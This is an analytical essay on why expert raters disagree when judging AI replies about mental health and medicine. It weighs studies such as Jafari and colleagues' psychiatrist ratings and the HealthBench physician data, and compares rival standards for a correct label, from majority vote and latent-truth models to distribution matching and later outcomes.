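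Chen and Zhang had crowdworkers rate the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments and the similarity of 50 word pairs. One group saw only the items. Another group also saw context, such as the message each comment was answering. A third group received guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements, for example that statements about policies rather than people are not toxic.

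For the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, context reduced ambiguity by 25.7%. For the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2%. The figures for word pairs were 21.4% and 22.2%. Each tenth had only five items, and extreme items tend to look less extreme when measured again. This regression to the mean probably doesn't fully explain the reductions, because context did not significantly reduce disagreement on the most disputed items, and guidelines did not significantly reduce ambiguity on the most ambiguous ones. When Chen and Zhang applied the guidelines to all the items, overall disagreement did not fall.

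Such guidelines can be arbitrary. In a training task that involved comparing the sizes of circular objects, the instructions allowed workers to count either only the circle or all the space the object takes up.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of language models' mental health advice, describes a similar attempt to clarify a rule. Two coders marked whether a reply recommended an intervention, advised against it, or was neutral or mixed. Nearly all their early disagreements were between "recommended" and "neutral", so the researchers clarified that boundary. Krippendorff's alpha for the four options then rose from 0.574 to 0.614.

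But the coders rated different replies in the second round, so the clearer rule may not have caused the rise. Alpha rose more, from 0.771 to 0.837, on the simpler question of whether a reply advised against an intervention. Both "recommended" and "neutral" count as the same answer to that question, so the new rule could not have affected it directly. A fair test would have the coders rate the same replies under both versions of the rule.

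### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the disagreement among experts about AI replies is principled. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and heavy drinking, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered each message, giving 360 replies.

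Three psychiatrists who had trained in the United States rated the replies. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The table gives the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater and each psychiatrist's average score:

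| Factor | ICC | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
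| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All of these ICCs are poor on the scale Jafari and colleagues use. Even for the mean of the three psychiatrists' ratings, the ICC ranged from 0.223 for boundaries to 0.556 for active listening.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but their figures put these topics near the top, not first. On average, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their shared mean by 0.602 points for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256), but it is only about a seventh of a point. Comparing topics from near opposite ends of a list of ten also exaggerates the gap's significance.

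The pattern was clearest in the boundaries scores, which measured how well a reply explained the AI's limits and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a 2. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2.

Jafari and colleagues then interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Rater A first asked of any reply, "could this hurt someone?", and generally passed those that avoided active harm, even when they offered little therapeutic help. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a cold reply may close the chat and never try again. Rater C stressed that a reply might suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another.

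The interviews also showed why the raters' scores for boundaries differed. Rater C gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Rater A required only that a reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Rater B said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues regard both A's and C's positions as defensible. They doubt that longer calibration or a process for settling disputes would help, since one psychiatrist would have to abandon a clinical philosophy.

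### Which way the harm scales run

The paper describes its harm scales in two conflicting ways. In the printed rubric, a severity score of 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and a 5 means no foreseeable harm. But in discussing the results, Jafari and colleagues write that higher scores mean more potential harm. They conclude that Rater C, who averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood, saw the replies as more dangerous than the other raters did.

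The printed rubric is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists saw it next to every reply. If the scale had run the other way, Rater C would have judged nearly every reply likely to cause death or irreversible harm. Jafari and colleagues also average all eight factors to compare the raters' strictness, which makes sense only if a high score is good on every factor.

On this reading, Rater C saw the least harm and Rater B the most. Rater C was still the strictest on the other six factors, averaging 3.27, compared with 3.70 for Rater B and 4.14 for Rater A.

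Jafari and colleagues cite Rater C's harm scores as evidence of a coherent view that AI replies are both dangerous and inadequate. But Rater C may hold a different coherent view, that replies are often inadequate but rarely dangerous. In the interview, Rater C described the harm mostly as a missed opportunity to direct someone towards appropriate help. If an account of a rater's philosophy can fit the scores whether they indicate high or low harm, the scores provide little support for it.

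### Whether the psychiatrists' disagreement was principled

Rater C's scores for boundaries were too regular to be careless slips, but an unclear rubric could have produced them. The rubric's level 2 described replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 described replies that clearly state the AI's role and recommend professional care when warranted. A reply with no disclaimer that sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description. Rater A could reasonably choose 4 because of the referral, and Rater C 2 because of the missing disclaimer.

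Two separate questions would have removed this ambiguity: whether the reply states that it comes from an AI, and whether it recommends professional help when needed. Raters A and C might then have agreed on nearly every answer, but they would still have disagreed about whether a chatbot should always include a disclaimer. That disagreement may well be principled, but Jafari and colleagues did not test whether it would persist with a clearer rubric or after a discussion of the reasons on each side.

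Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used a more specific rubric. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, many of whom were at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation, using a form with 30 defined items covering five areas of safety. Under this rubric, a chatbot that fails to disclose its AI status or remind the user of it loses the top rating for boundaries, which settles the dispute between Raters A and C. Alpha was 0.77 across the five areas together, compared with the 0.147 that Jafari and colleagues found across their eight factors.

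The rubric may not fully explain the clinicians' agreement. They all worked for Spring Health, which developed the test, and they received training and regular feedback. They also rated whole conversations, which gave them more context than a single reply. Rules about disclaimers evidently don't settle every dispute about safety, since the three clinicians were unanimous on only 336 of 450 ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other.

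The interviews by Jafari and colleagues also contain evidence that raters lacked information about the users. Rater B said that the same reply could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, adding, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Rater C insisted on disclaimers partly because the rater did not know how isolated users were or whom they could consult. A few sentences about each user might have brought some of the ratings closer together.

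Jafari and colleagues also rely on a negative alpha for boundaries (−0.203), which they interpret as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others systematically scored it low. But a consistent difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. Suppose two raters give every reply a 4 and a third gives every reply a 2. Alpha is then −0.5, even though no rater scored any reply above another. The small positive ICC for boundaries suggests that the psychiatrists' scores tended slightly to rise and fall together.

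Like kappa, alpha can be low simply because the items hardly vary. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters judged how far a model had recognised a user's delusions on each simulated day. Alpha was negative for the four models that never got beyond the lowest stage of recognition, even though the raters agreed most on those models.

A consistent difference between raters is not always principled either. In the same study, a second coder checked 43 days and disagreed with the first coder nine times, each time because the second coder applied the definitions more strictly. That strictness may have been only a habit, and one of the coders might readily have changed their judgments if the two had discussed a few examples.

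Low agreement is also common outside mental health. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) reports a single-rater ICC of 0.272 for the overall quality of replies about diabetes, close to the 0.269 that Jafari and colleagues obtained by pooling their factors. The lowest ICC for any factor was 0.087 in both studies. Diabetes care has blood tests and detailed guidelines, so an ICC this low is not by itself evidence of rival clinical philosophies.

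Also, only one rater represented each of the three orientations, so Rater C's scores might reflect a culturally informed approach to psychiatry or only Rater C's individual judgment. Researchers could recruit ten psychiatrists of each orientation and check whether those who share an orientation agree with one another more than with the rest. They should record the orientations before anyone sees a reply, because people who explain their ratings afterwards may make them sound more principled than they were.

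Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. They have good evidence that psychiatrists applied different rules for boundaries, but they do not establish how much of the disagreement on the other seven factors was principled.

### Sixty thousand judgments by physicians

A much larger study suggests that differences in experts' general strictness explain little of the variation in their ratings of AI replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating AI answers to medical questions. In each case, physicians judged, yes or no, whether one reply met one of 34 criteria. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

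About 77% of all judgments were yes, so two judgments picked at random would differ 35% of the time. The physicians' kappa, which corrects for this chance disagreement, was about 0.36.

Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in the yes-or-no labels and the identity of the physician explained 2.4%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Removing the votes of the seven physicians with the most unusual grading patterns lowered the rate of split cases by only 0.06 percentage points.

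The 2.4% covers only a physician's general tendency to say yes. A physician might be strict about emergency referrals and lenient about how a reply expresses uncertainty, and the two could cancel out. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed for each physician's own way of applying each criterion, it accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion. That would be roughly 8% of the total variance, more than three times the share from general leniency. A strict rule about disclaimers, like Rater C's, would be part of this 8%.

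The statistical model has no term for the individual case, so the unexplained 81.8% includes both disagreement and real differences between replies that both physicians recognised. If physicians split on 22.5% of cases, disagreement accounts for only a little over 60% of the variance in labels. Roughly a quarter of the unexplained part must therefore come from physicians agreeing that some replies met a criterion and others did not.

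Borgohain and Mariathas tried to explain the splits with many features, including medical specialty, the wording of the criteria and the length of the reply. The most useful was a set of tags that other physicians had given to the users' questions by consensus:

| Type of question | Cases | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
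| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous phrasing multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

This is good evidence that ambiguity causes some of the disagreement, but the effect is limited. If better questions lowered the 28.0% to 13.2%, the share of these cases with a split would fall from about 19% to 13%, and more than two thirds of the splits would remain. Questions with missing context may also differ from the others in other ways, and nobody supplied the missing facts to see whether the physicians then agreed.

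The result for genuine medical uncertainty is not evidence against principled disagreement. Medical uncertainty means that nobody knows the answer, for example which of two treatments works better, and physicians can all agree that a good reply should admit this. Principled disagreement is about what makes a reply good, such as how readily it should send people to an emergency department. Physicians can disagree about that even when the medical facts are certain.

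### Why one judgment per physician is not enough

No physician in the HealthBench data judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. Pattern noise is their term for a physician's stable reaction to a particular case. Occasion noise would change if the physician judged the case again on another day.

Suppose half of all physicians' judgments on a case are yes. Half of the physicians might always say yes and the other half always no, or every physician might be undecided and answer as if by tossing a coin. In both situations, two physicians chosen at random will disagree half the time, so no amount of such data can distinguish the two situations. Asking the same physicians again can, because those with stable views would always repeat their answers, while undecided ones would repeat theirs only half the time.

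Adding more physicians would not solve this problem if each judged the case only once. The HealthBench data also rarely show whether a split was one physician disagreeing with a large majority or an even division, because 94.1% of the cases had two graders.

Some of the disagreement is probably occasion noise. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For slides with atypia, a borderline category of abnormal cells, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of the unexplained variance in HealthBench, but reading slides is a different task and they have no direct evidence for that range.

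Repeated ratings would separate inconsistent judgments from stable ones, but a physician who has misread a criterion will apply it wrongly every time. To find out which stable judgments were errors, researchers would still have to ask the physicians for their reasons.

The study by Jafari and colleagues has the same gap, since each psychiatrist rated each reply only once. Rater C would probably have given similar scores for boundaries a month later. But for active listening, the ICC was only 0.295 even though the psychiatrists' average scores were within 0.4 points of one another. Steady differences in strictness probably explain little of that disagreement, and some of it may have arisen because individual psychiatrists rated inconsistently.

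### When a split signals a mistake

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which an AI system checked transcripts of 124 urology consultations and flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists then judged which flags were meaningful. They applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement. If one urologist accepted 60 of 100 flags and another accepted 30, the AI system's precision would be 60% or 30%, depending on whose judgment the evaluators used.

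Even when the urologists see the same material, gaps in it can leave a case ambiguous. In *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, a policy article that shares several authors with the audit, Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) note that a doctor's decision may depend on test results, earlier appointments or unspoken reasoning. Suppose a surgeon does not mention a non-surgical option that the guidelines recommend discussing. One urologist may assume that the surgeon covered it at an earlier visit, while another treats it as an omission. The patient's full record could show whether the earlier discussion took place.

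Misrai and colleagues propose letting reviewers answer "indeterminate" when the information is insufficient. That would stop some ambiguous cases from looking like firm disagreements. They also hold that a justified departure from a guideline is not an error. Two urologists might agree that a surgeon departed from the guideline and still disagree about whether the patient's circumstances justified it.

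Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore distinguish between criteria by what a disagreement means. Their example is an AI system that writes up a consultation in which the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned. If two clinicians disagree about whether the note contains that instruction, one has made a mistake, and they can settle it by checking the note. But careful clinicians can disagree about whether the note is complete enough, because they can differ on how much detail a note needs. Abou Mrad and colleagues would keep that disagreement on record.

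A single criterion often combines a factual question with an evaluative one. "Is this reply clear about its limits?" covers both whether the reply has a disclaimer and whether it needs one. Splitting the criterion lets researchers correct mistakes about whether a disclaimer is present without treating one view of its importance as an error. The factual question can also be ambiguous, since raters may disagree about whether "I can't replace your doctor" counts as a disclaimer. A definition with a few examples would probably settle that disagreement.

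### What the designs can and cannot tell apart

The studies differ in what they can reveal about the causes of disagreement:

| Study | What it can identify | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | Uncertainty within each rater and conflict between raters | Unclear instructions and principled disagreement |
| Jafari and colleagues | Steady differences between three raters, with their stated reasons | An unclear rubric and principled disagreement |
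| Bentley and colleagues | How far clinicians agree under detailed rules | Accepting a rule and merely following it |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | General leniency and a link with missing context | Slips and stable judgments about a case |
| The urology audit | How much the choice of expert can affect an AI system's score | Error, missing information and principled disagreement |

A study could separate error, ambiguity and principled disagreement by having the same raters judge the same items more than once. Some raters would repeat the task unchanged, to show how often ratings change anyway. The others would receive extra information or a clearer rule. If 15% of ratings changed in the first group and 35% in the second, the additions would account for about 20 percentage points. The researchers would then ask the raters who still disagreed to explain their labels, respond to one another's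 reasons and say whether they accepted the rule. Because this would be expensive, researchers could limit it to a sample of the disputed items.

The ten clinicians who split six to four over one interview could go through the same steps. Suppose on a second reading, two of the four who said no notice an answer about sleep they had overlooked and change to yes. The researchers then tell everyone that the symptoms have lasted 16 days, and a third clinician, who had doubted they had lasted two weeks, also changes to yes. The fourth still says no, because the patient's husband died three weeks ago and this clinician follows the stricter ICD-11 rule on grief. If the researchers tell everyone to use DSM-5, all ten will say yes, but the fourth may still believe the patient is grieving, not depressed.

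## Rival standards for a correct judgment

People who test AI systems use at least seven standards for a correct judgment, and the ten clinicians' unanimous yes under DSM-5 may be correct by one and incorrect by another. The table applies these standards to the clinicians' original vote of six to four. Classifier A gives the patient a 0.95 probability of depression, and classifier B gives 0.60.

| Standard | A correct judgment matches | Classifiers A and B |
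|---|---|---|
| Majority | The answer most raters gave | Both right |
| Panel verdict | The answer the raters settle on together | A is closer if the panel says yes, B if it says no |
| Hidden truth | The answer a statistical model infers from the ratings | A is closer if all ten clinicians are equally accurate |
| Distribution | The share of raters who gave each answer | B is exact, A is far off |
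| Defensible answers | Any answer that enough raters find reasonable | Both right, and a classifier that says no may be right too |
| Stated definition | The answer that follows from the definition and the facts | Depends on the patient's symptoms, and the vote is irrelevant |
| Later outcome | What happens to such patients | A is closer if more than 77.5% stay ill, otherwise B |

### Majority votes and panel verdicts

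When raters are usually right and err independently, their majority vote is typically more accurate than a single rater's judgment, and nobody has to decide beforehand which clinician to trust.

If each clinician is right in only 40% of difficult cases of some kind, the majority vote of eleven clinicians is right in just 25% of them. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues warn in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) that a case can be so complex that most raters get it wrong and the real experts are in the minority.

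A majority vote among experts can also produce the wrong label. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) describe a task in which raters labelled the medical relation expressed in a sentence. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts labelled the relation as causal because they knew that one condition causes the other. Lay raters read the sentence more literally and correctly marked no relation.

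Defenders of majority voting can require a clearer majority. Basile and colleagues describe a rule that uses at least 12 raters and discards any item without a statistically significant majority. The rule would drop this patient, because ten coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to four about 75% of the time. It removes weak labels, but also many of the disputed cases on which A and B differ most. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) keeps disputed items and scores models on them separately from the agreed ones. Neither method detects a large majority that is wrong.

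Many evaluators ask a panel to discuss disputed items and agree on one verdict. Discussion, unlike a vote, lets one clinician point out an answer about sleep that the others missed. But Jafari and colleagues worry that prolonged discussion measures conformity, and that settling a dispute this way presupposes that a correct answer exists. A panel can also unintentionally suppress a well-founded dissent because, according to Basile and colleagues, some people are intimidated in group debates.

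Panels can reduce this pressure by having members write down their answers and reasons before they meet, and by publishing any dissent with the verdict. In the Delphi method, members revise their answers over several rounds, usually without knowing who gave which answer. The verdict gains support if three of the four clinicians who said no change their minds after rereading a passage of the interview, but not if they do so after the most senior clinician speaks. These precautions do not help when members disagree about what depression is, because rereading the interview will not resolve that disagreement.

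### Inferring a hidden truth

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records that contain errors, even when nobody knows the patient's true response.

The method starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote on each item. Researchers use these to estimate how often each rater says yes when the label is yes and when it is no. They then recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate, and repeat both steps until the estimates barely change.

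The result can overrule the majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), two raters put an item in category 1 and a third puts it in category 2. Only 20% of items belong to category 1. The first two raters recognise such items 75% and 65% of the time, but they also put 40% and 30% of category 2 items there. The third rater is right about 90% of category 1 items and 80% of category 2 items. Multiplying how common each category is by the chance of these three answers gives:

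Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of category 1 is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 0.11, although two of the three raters chose it.

Suppose that 30% of the clinic's patients are depressed, and that each of the ten clinicians misdiagnoses 20% of the depressed patients and 20% of the others. If six clinicians say a patient is depressed and four say no, the probability of depression is 0.87, and A is closer than B. But suppose the six who said yes detect 90% of depressed patients and also diagnose 60% of the others, while the four who said no detect 80% and wrongly diagnose only 10%. The probability then falls to about 0.01, and both classifiers are badly wrong.

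This standard makes good use of differences in raters' skill, but it assumes there is a truth to estimate. Given votes on which of two poems is better, the method would still produce a "true" answer for every pair. The ratings alone do not determine which answer is true. If researchers swapped yes and no in every estimated answer and adjusted the error rates to match, the model would fit the ratings equally well. They normally choose between the two versions by assuming most raters do better than chance. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model fails if too many raters consistently give the wrong answer.

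Supporters can reply that the assumption of a single truth is reasonable for many questions, such as whether the patient reported waking early. Researchers can also include some items with known answers and check whether the model recovers them. For more doubtful cases, Chew and colleagues offer a way to say how far the assumption holds:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is a shared true label for item j, and δᵢⱼ is how far rater i's own considered view differs from it. A single true label is a sensible target if these differences are small, but if they are large, the estimate describes the centre of the raters' opinions, which may not be anyone's considered view.

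### Matching the spread of answers

Developers can also ask a classifier to predict how the raters will split. One common measure of its error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σ p · ln(p / q)

For each possible answer, p is the share of raters who gave it and q is the probability the classifier gave it. The sum is 0 for an exact match and grows as the match gets worse. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For classifier A,

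0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.95) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.05) ≈ 0.56 nats

B's divergence is 0. A's is higher because A gave a probability of only 0.05 to an answer that 40% of the clinicians chose. If A had given depression a probability of 1, its divergence would have been infinite.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that an automated judge stands in for a pool of experts and so should predict their answers. If the experts disagree, a judge that correctly predicts the split has not made an error. The prediction is also informative, since a patient who learns that four in ten clinicians would reject the diagnosis has a reason to seek a second opinion.

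However, B's exact match may be partly luck. With six yeses from ten clinicians, the share of the wider profession who would say yes could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If it were 83%, A would be closer than B. Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers in their task settled at 15 to 20 raters per sentence. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) write in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that a representative picture of a population's views takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item.

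A more serious problem is that a classifier can match raters perfectly by copying their prejudices. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The choice of population matters just as much. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compared a language model's answers to the World Values Survey, which includes a question on whether respondents would object to having homosexuals as neighbours, with the answers of people in different countries. The model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. The comparison shows whose views the model resembles, but matching one country's answers more closely would not make the model right about gay people.

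If 5% of clinicians carelessly tick the wrong box, a perfect forecast of their answers also includes those errors. Researchers can remove some of these errors first. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the VariErr dataset, in which four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. They then judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, was valid. A label that its own annotator later rejects is probably a mistake.

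Prejudice is harder to remove from the labels, because a prejudiced rater may stand by their answer. The best defence is to treat the distribution of labels only as a forecast of how raters would answer. A forecast that forty per cent of these clinicians would say no can be accurate whether or not they ought to say no.

### Accepting any defensible answer

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that a question can have more than one acceptable answer, using the example of when Malaysia became independent. One person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another may say 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Marking either date wrong would penalise a system for a reasonable reading of the question.

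Some of the clinicians who split may likewise find both answers reasonable. Suppose three accept only yes, two accept only no, and five accept either. If three of those five say yes when they have to choose, the vote is six to four for yes. But eight clinicians accept yes and seven accept no, so both answers are correct if a correct answer is one that at least half the raters accept.

The set of acceptable answers can become so wide that no answer counts as wrong. If a single rater's approval were enough, and each of ten raters carelessly approved a given bad answer 5% of the time, the set would include that answer 40% of the time. Chua and colleagues accept that an answer is not valid just because somebody prefers it.

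A study by Chua and colleagues shows how hard it is to establish which answers are valid. Twenty Malaysian participants judged AI replies to 107 prompts about matters such as religion and local customs. Three participants judged the three replies to each prompt, marking each one acceptable or not. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies were each accepted by two or more participants. Chua and colleagues call the additional replies a "hidden consensus" that would be lost if only the most popular reply counted.

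But participants accepted 65% of all the replies. If they had accepted replies at that rate at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had at least two majority-approved replies. The study shows that people often accept more than one reply, but the 79% is not evidence that they agreed on which ones. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, and Chua and colleagues report that some of the discarded replies reflected coherent local or cultural viewpoints.

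Evaluators can limit the set of acceptable answers by requiring a reason for each answer and rejecting reasons that rest on a factual mistake. For example, if a clinician answers "no" because the interview never mentions sleep, but the patient described weeks of insomnia, that reason does not make the answer acceptable. Where every possible answer to an item remains acceptable, any classifier would get full marks, so evaluators should report those items separately.

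### Applying a stated definition

If the patient meets the DSM-5 criteria, "yes" is correct even if all ten clinicians said no. If the patient has only four of the five symptoms that DSM-5 requires, the six clinicians who said yes were wrong. Both classifiers were also wrong, and A was more confident in the wrong answer than B.

A stated definition can make raters far more consistent, but only if it is detailed. Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts. The group that said whether they personally felt each post was hateful had a kappa of 0.20. The group given only a short definition of hate speech had a kappa of 0.15, and the group that applied detailed guidelines had a kappa of 0.78.

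Röttger and colleagues distinguish descriptive labeling, which records annotators' own opinions, from prescriptive labeling, which has annotators apply a set policy. They recommend that researchers choose one openly, because a dataset that mixes the two serves neither purpose well. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company that moderates posts needs prescriptive ones.

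Aroyo and Welty object that detailed guidelines raise agreement by forcing people to give answers they may not believe. One set of guidelines assumed that geographic relations never change, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere "to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counted as meaning that she was located in the capital. Every rater could apply the rule correctly and still misreport what the sentence means. People also dispute definitions in psychiatry, including in the case of grief.

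Someone who defends this standard can make the narrower claim that a case meets the written criteria. "This patient meets the DSM-5 criteria" can be true even if DSM-5 is wrong about grief, and a critic who rejects the criteria can still check it. Röttger and colleagues value this openness because people can challenge a written rule. But the patient may have wanted to know whether they were ill, which the narrower claim doesn't fully answer.

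Definitions also have gaps. Röttger and colleagues note that even extensive legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. When a definition does not settle a case, evaluators need another standard, or they should record that the case has no determinate answer.

### Waiting for the outcome

A later outcome can show that everyone who made the original judgment was wrong. A psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues noted that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now but delay treatment for years. A panel that rates the reply the same day cannot know whether it will cause such a delay.

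Suppose the evaluators follow many patients like the one in the example and treat each classifier's probability as a forecast that the patient will still be ill after six months. The usual penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if still ill, 0 if recovered), so the clinicians' vote doesn't affect it. A has the lower average penalty if more than 77.5% of the patients are still ill, and B does if fewer are.

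However, a judgment can change the outcome meant to test it. Suppose 90 of 100 such patients would stay ill without treatment. A clinic treats all of them because A gave each a probability of 0.95, and only 45 are still ill six months later. B's 0.60 now looks more accurate, even though A's 0.95 was the better forecast of what would have happened without treatment. A diagnosis can also make a prediction of illness look more accurate, if it discourages people and makes their recovery less likely.

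Researchers can avoid this by hiding the classifier's answers from the clinicians during the test, or by forecasting the outcome under one specified treatment. Hiding a warning that someone may be about to attempt suicide would be unethical, so researchers can't use the first method for some judgments.

An outcome is also a poor test of a single diagnosis, because a person who recovers within a month may still have been depressed, and a person who stays unwell may have had something else. Outcomes are more useful for comparing classifiers over many patients, if people agree on which outcome matters.

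### The view that disagreement is information

Several of these standards became popular in AI research because researchers changed how they regard disagreement. They used to treat it mainly as a sign of careless raters or poor instructions. Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that it is "not noise but signal". In their medical task, raters agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expressed a treatment relation. They disagreed about a sentence saying that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. The disagreement reflected the sentence's vagueness, since it only hints that antibiotics treat the disease.

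Aroyo and Welty claim that, outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative and closely tied to consensus. Their own examples count against this. When they say that experts saw relations the sentences did not express, they appeal to the meaning of the sentences rather than to consensus. They also label a rater as low quality if that rater consistently disagrees with the crowd and with every other individual rater. This helps catch people who answer at random, but it could also exclude the only person who understands the task.

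Basile and colleagues developed the idea in 2021 as "data perspectivism", and Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a version with the same title in 2023. The weak form collects many opinions but reduces them to one label, while the strong form keeps all the labels for training and testing. They applied the idea to medicine as well as language, citing agreement of only 0.25 (kappa) in grading slides of ovarian cancer.

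Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, preferred "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Plank distinguished plausible variation from errors such as slips of attention. Plank also complained that many researchers who trained models on varied labels still tested them against a single label per item.

Some tests have since changed. In 2025, LeWiDi, a competition series that Leonardelli and colleagues help run, scored models only on how well they predicted the distribution of answers or individual annotators' answers. The older habit persists elsewhere. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research from 2020 to 2025 and describe a "consensus trap", in which researchers treat human disagreement as technical noise.

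Recent studies also consider that some disagreement over labels may be error rather than signal. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines the cues behind people's labels to estimate how much of the variation comes from misinterpretation. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* does not assume in advance that variation is either signal or noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites an earlier finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persists as researchers collect more ratings. Random slips are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a common misunderstanding or prejudice could also persist.

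Lail tested whether it helps to separate disagreement among people from an AI judge's uncertainty about what people think. The data were 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 annotators. The judge predicted how the annotators would split, and Lail compared rules for choosing a tenth of the items to send for more human labels. Choosing the items where the judge seemed least certain of the split removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for choosing those with the most total uncertainty, which also includes disagreement among annotators.

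This supports the view that some disagreement is a stable fact about the raters, and that collecting more labels will describe it but not reduce it. The practical case for Lail's method is weaker, because simply choosing the items with the fewest existing labels removed 14.3 units, almost as much as the method did. The result also does not show that the annotators' different answers were all reasonable.

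### Averaging experts with different outlooks

When experts estimate the same quantity, averaging their answers cancels some of their errors. Jafari and colleagues argue that when experts apply different standards, averaging mixes those standards instead. In their study, one psychiatrist (Rater A) often gave a reply 4 for boundaries when another (Rater C), who insisted on an AI disclaimer, gave it 2. The mean is 3, which neither psychiatrist's rule would produce. An AI system trained on such averages would learn a standard that no psychiatrist had defended.

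Pooling can even break a rule that every expert accepts. Suppose three clinicians agree that a patient is depressed only if the patient has enough symptoms and no medical condition explains them better:

| Clinician | Enough symptoms? | No better medical explanation? | Depressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

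Each clinician's answers are consistent, but by majority the patient meets both conditions for depression and is still not depressed. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A classifier trained on all three majority labels would learn from a set of answers that no consistent clinician could give.

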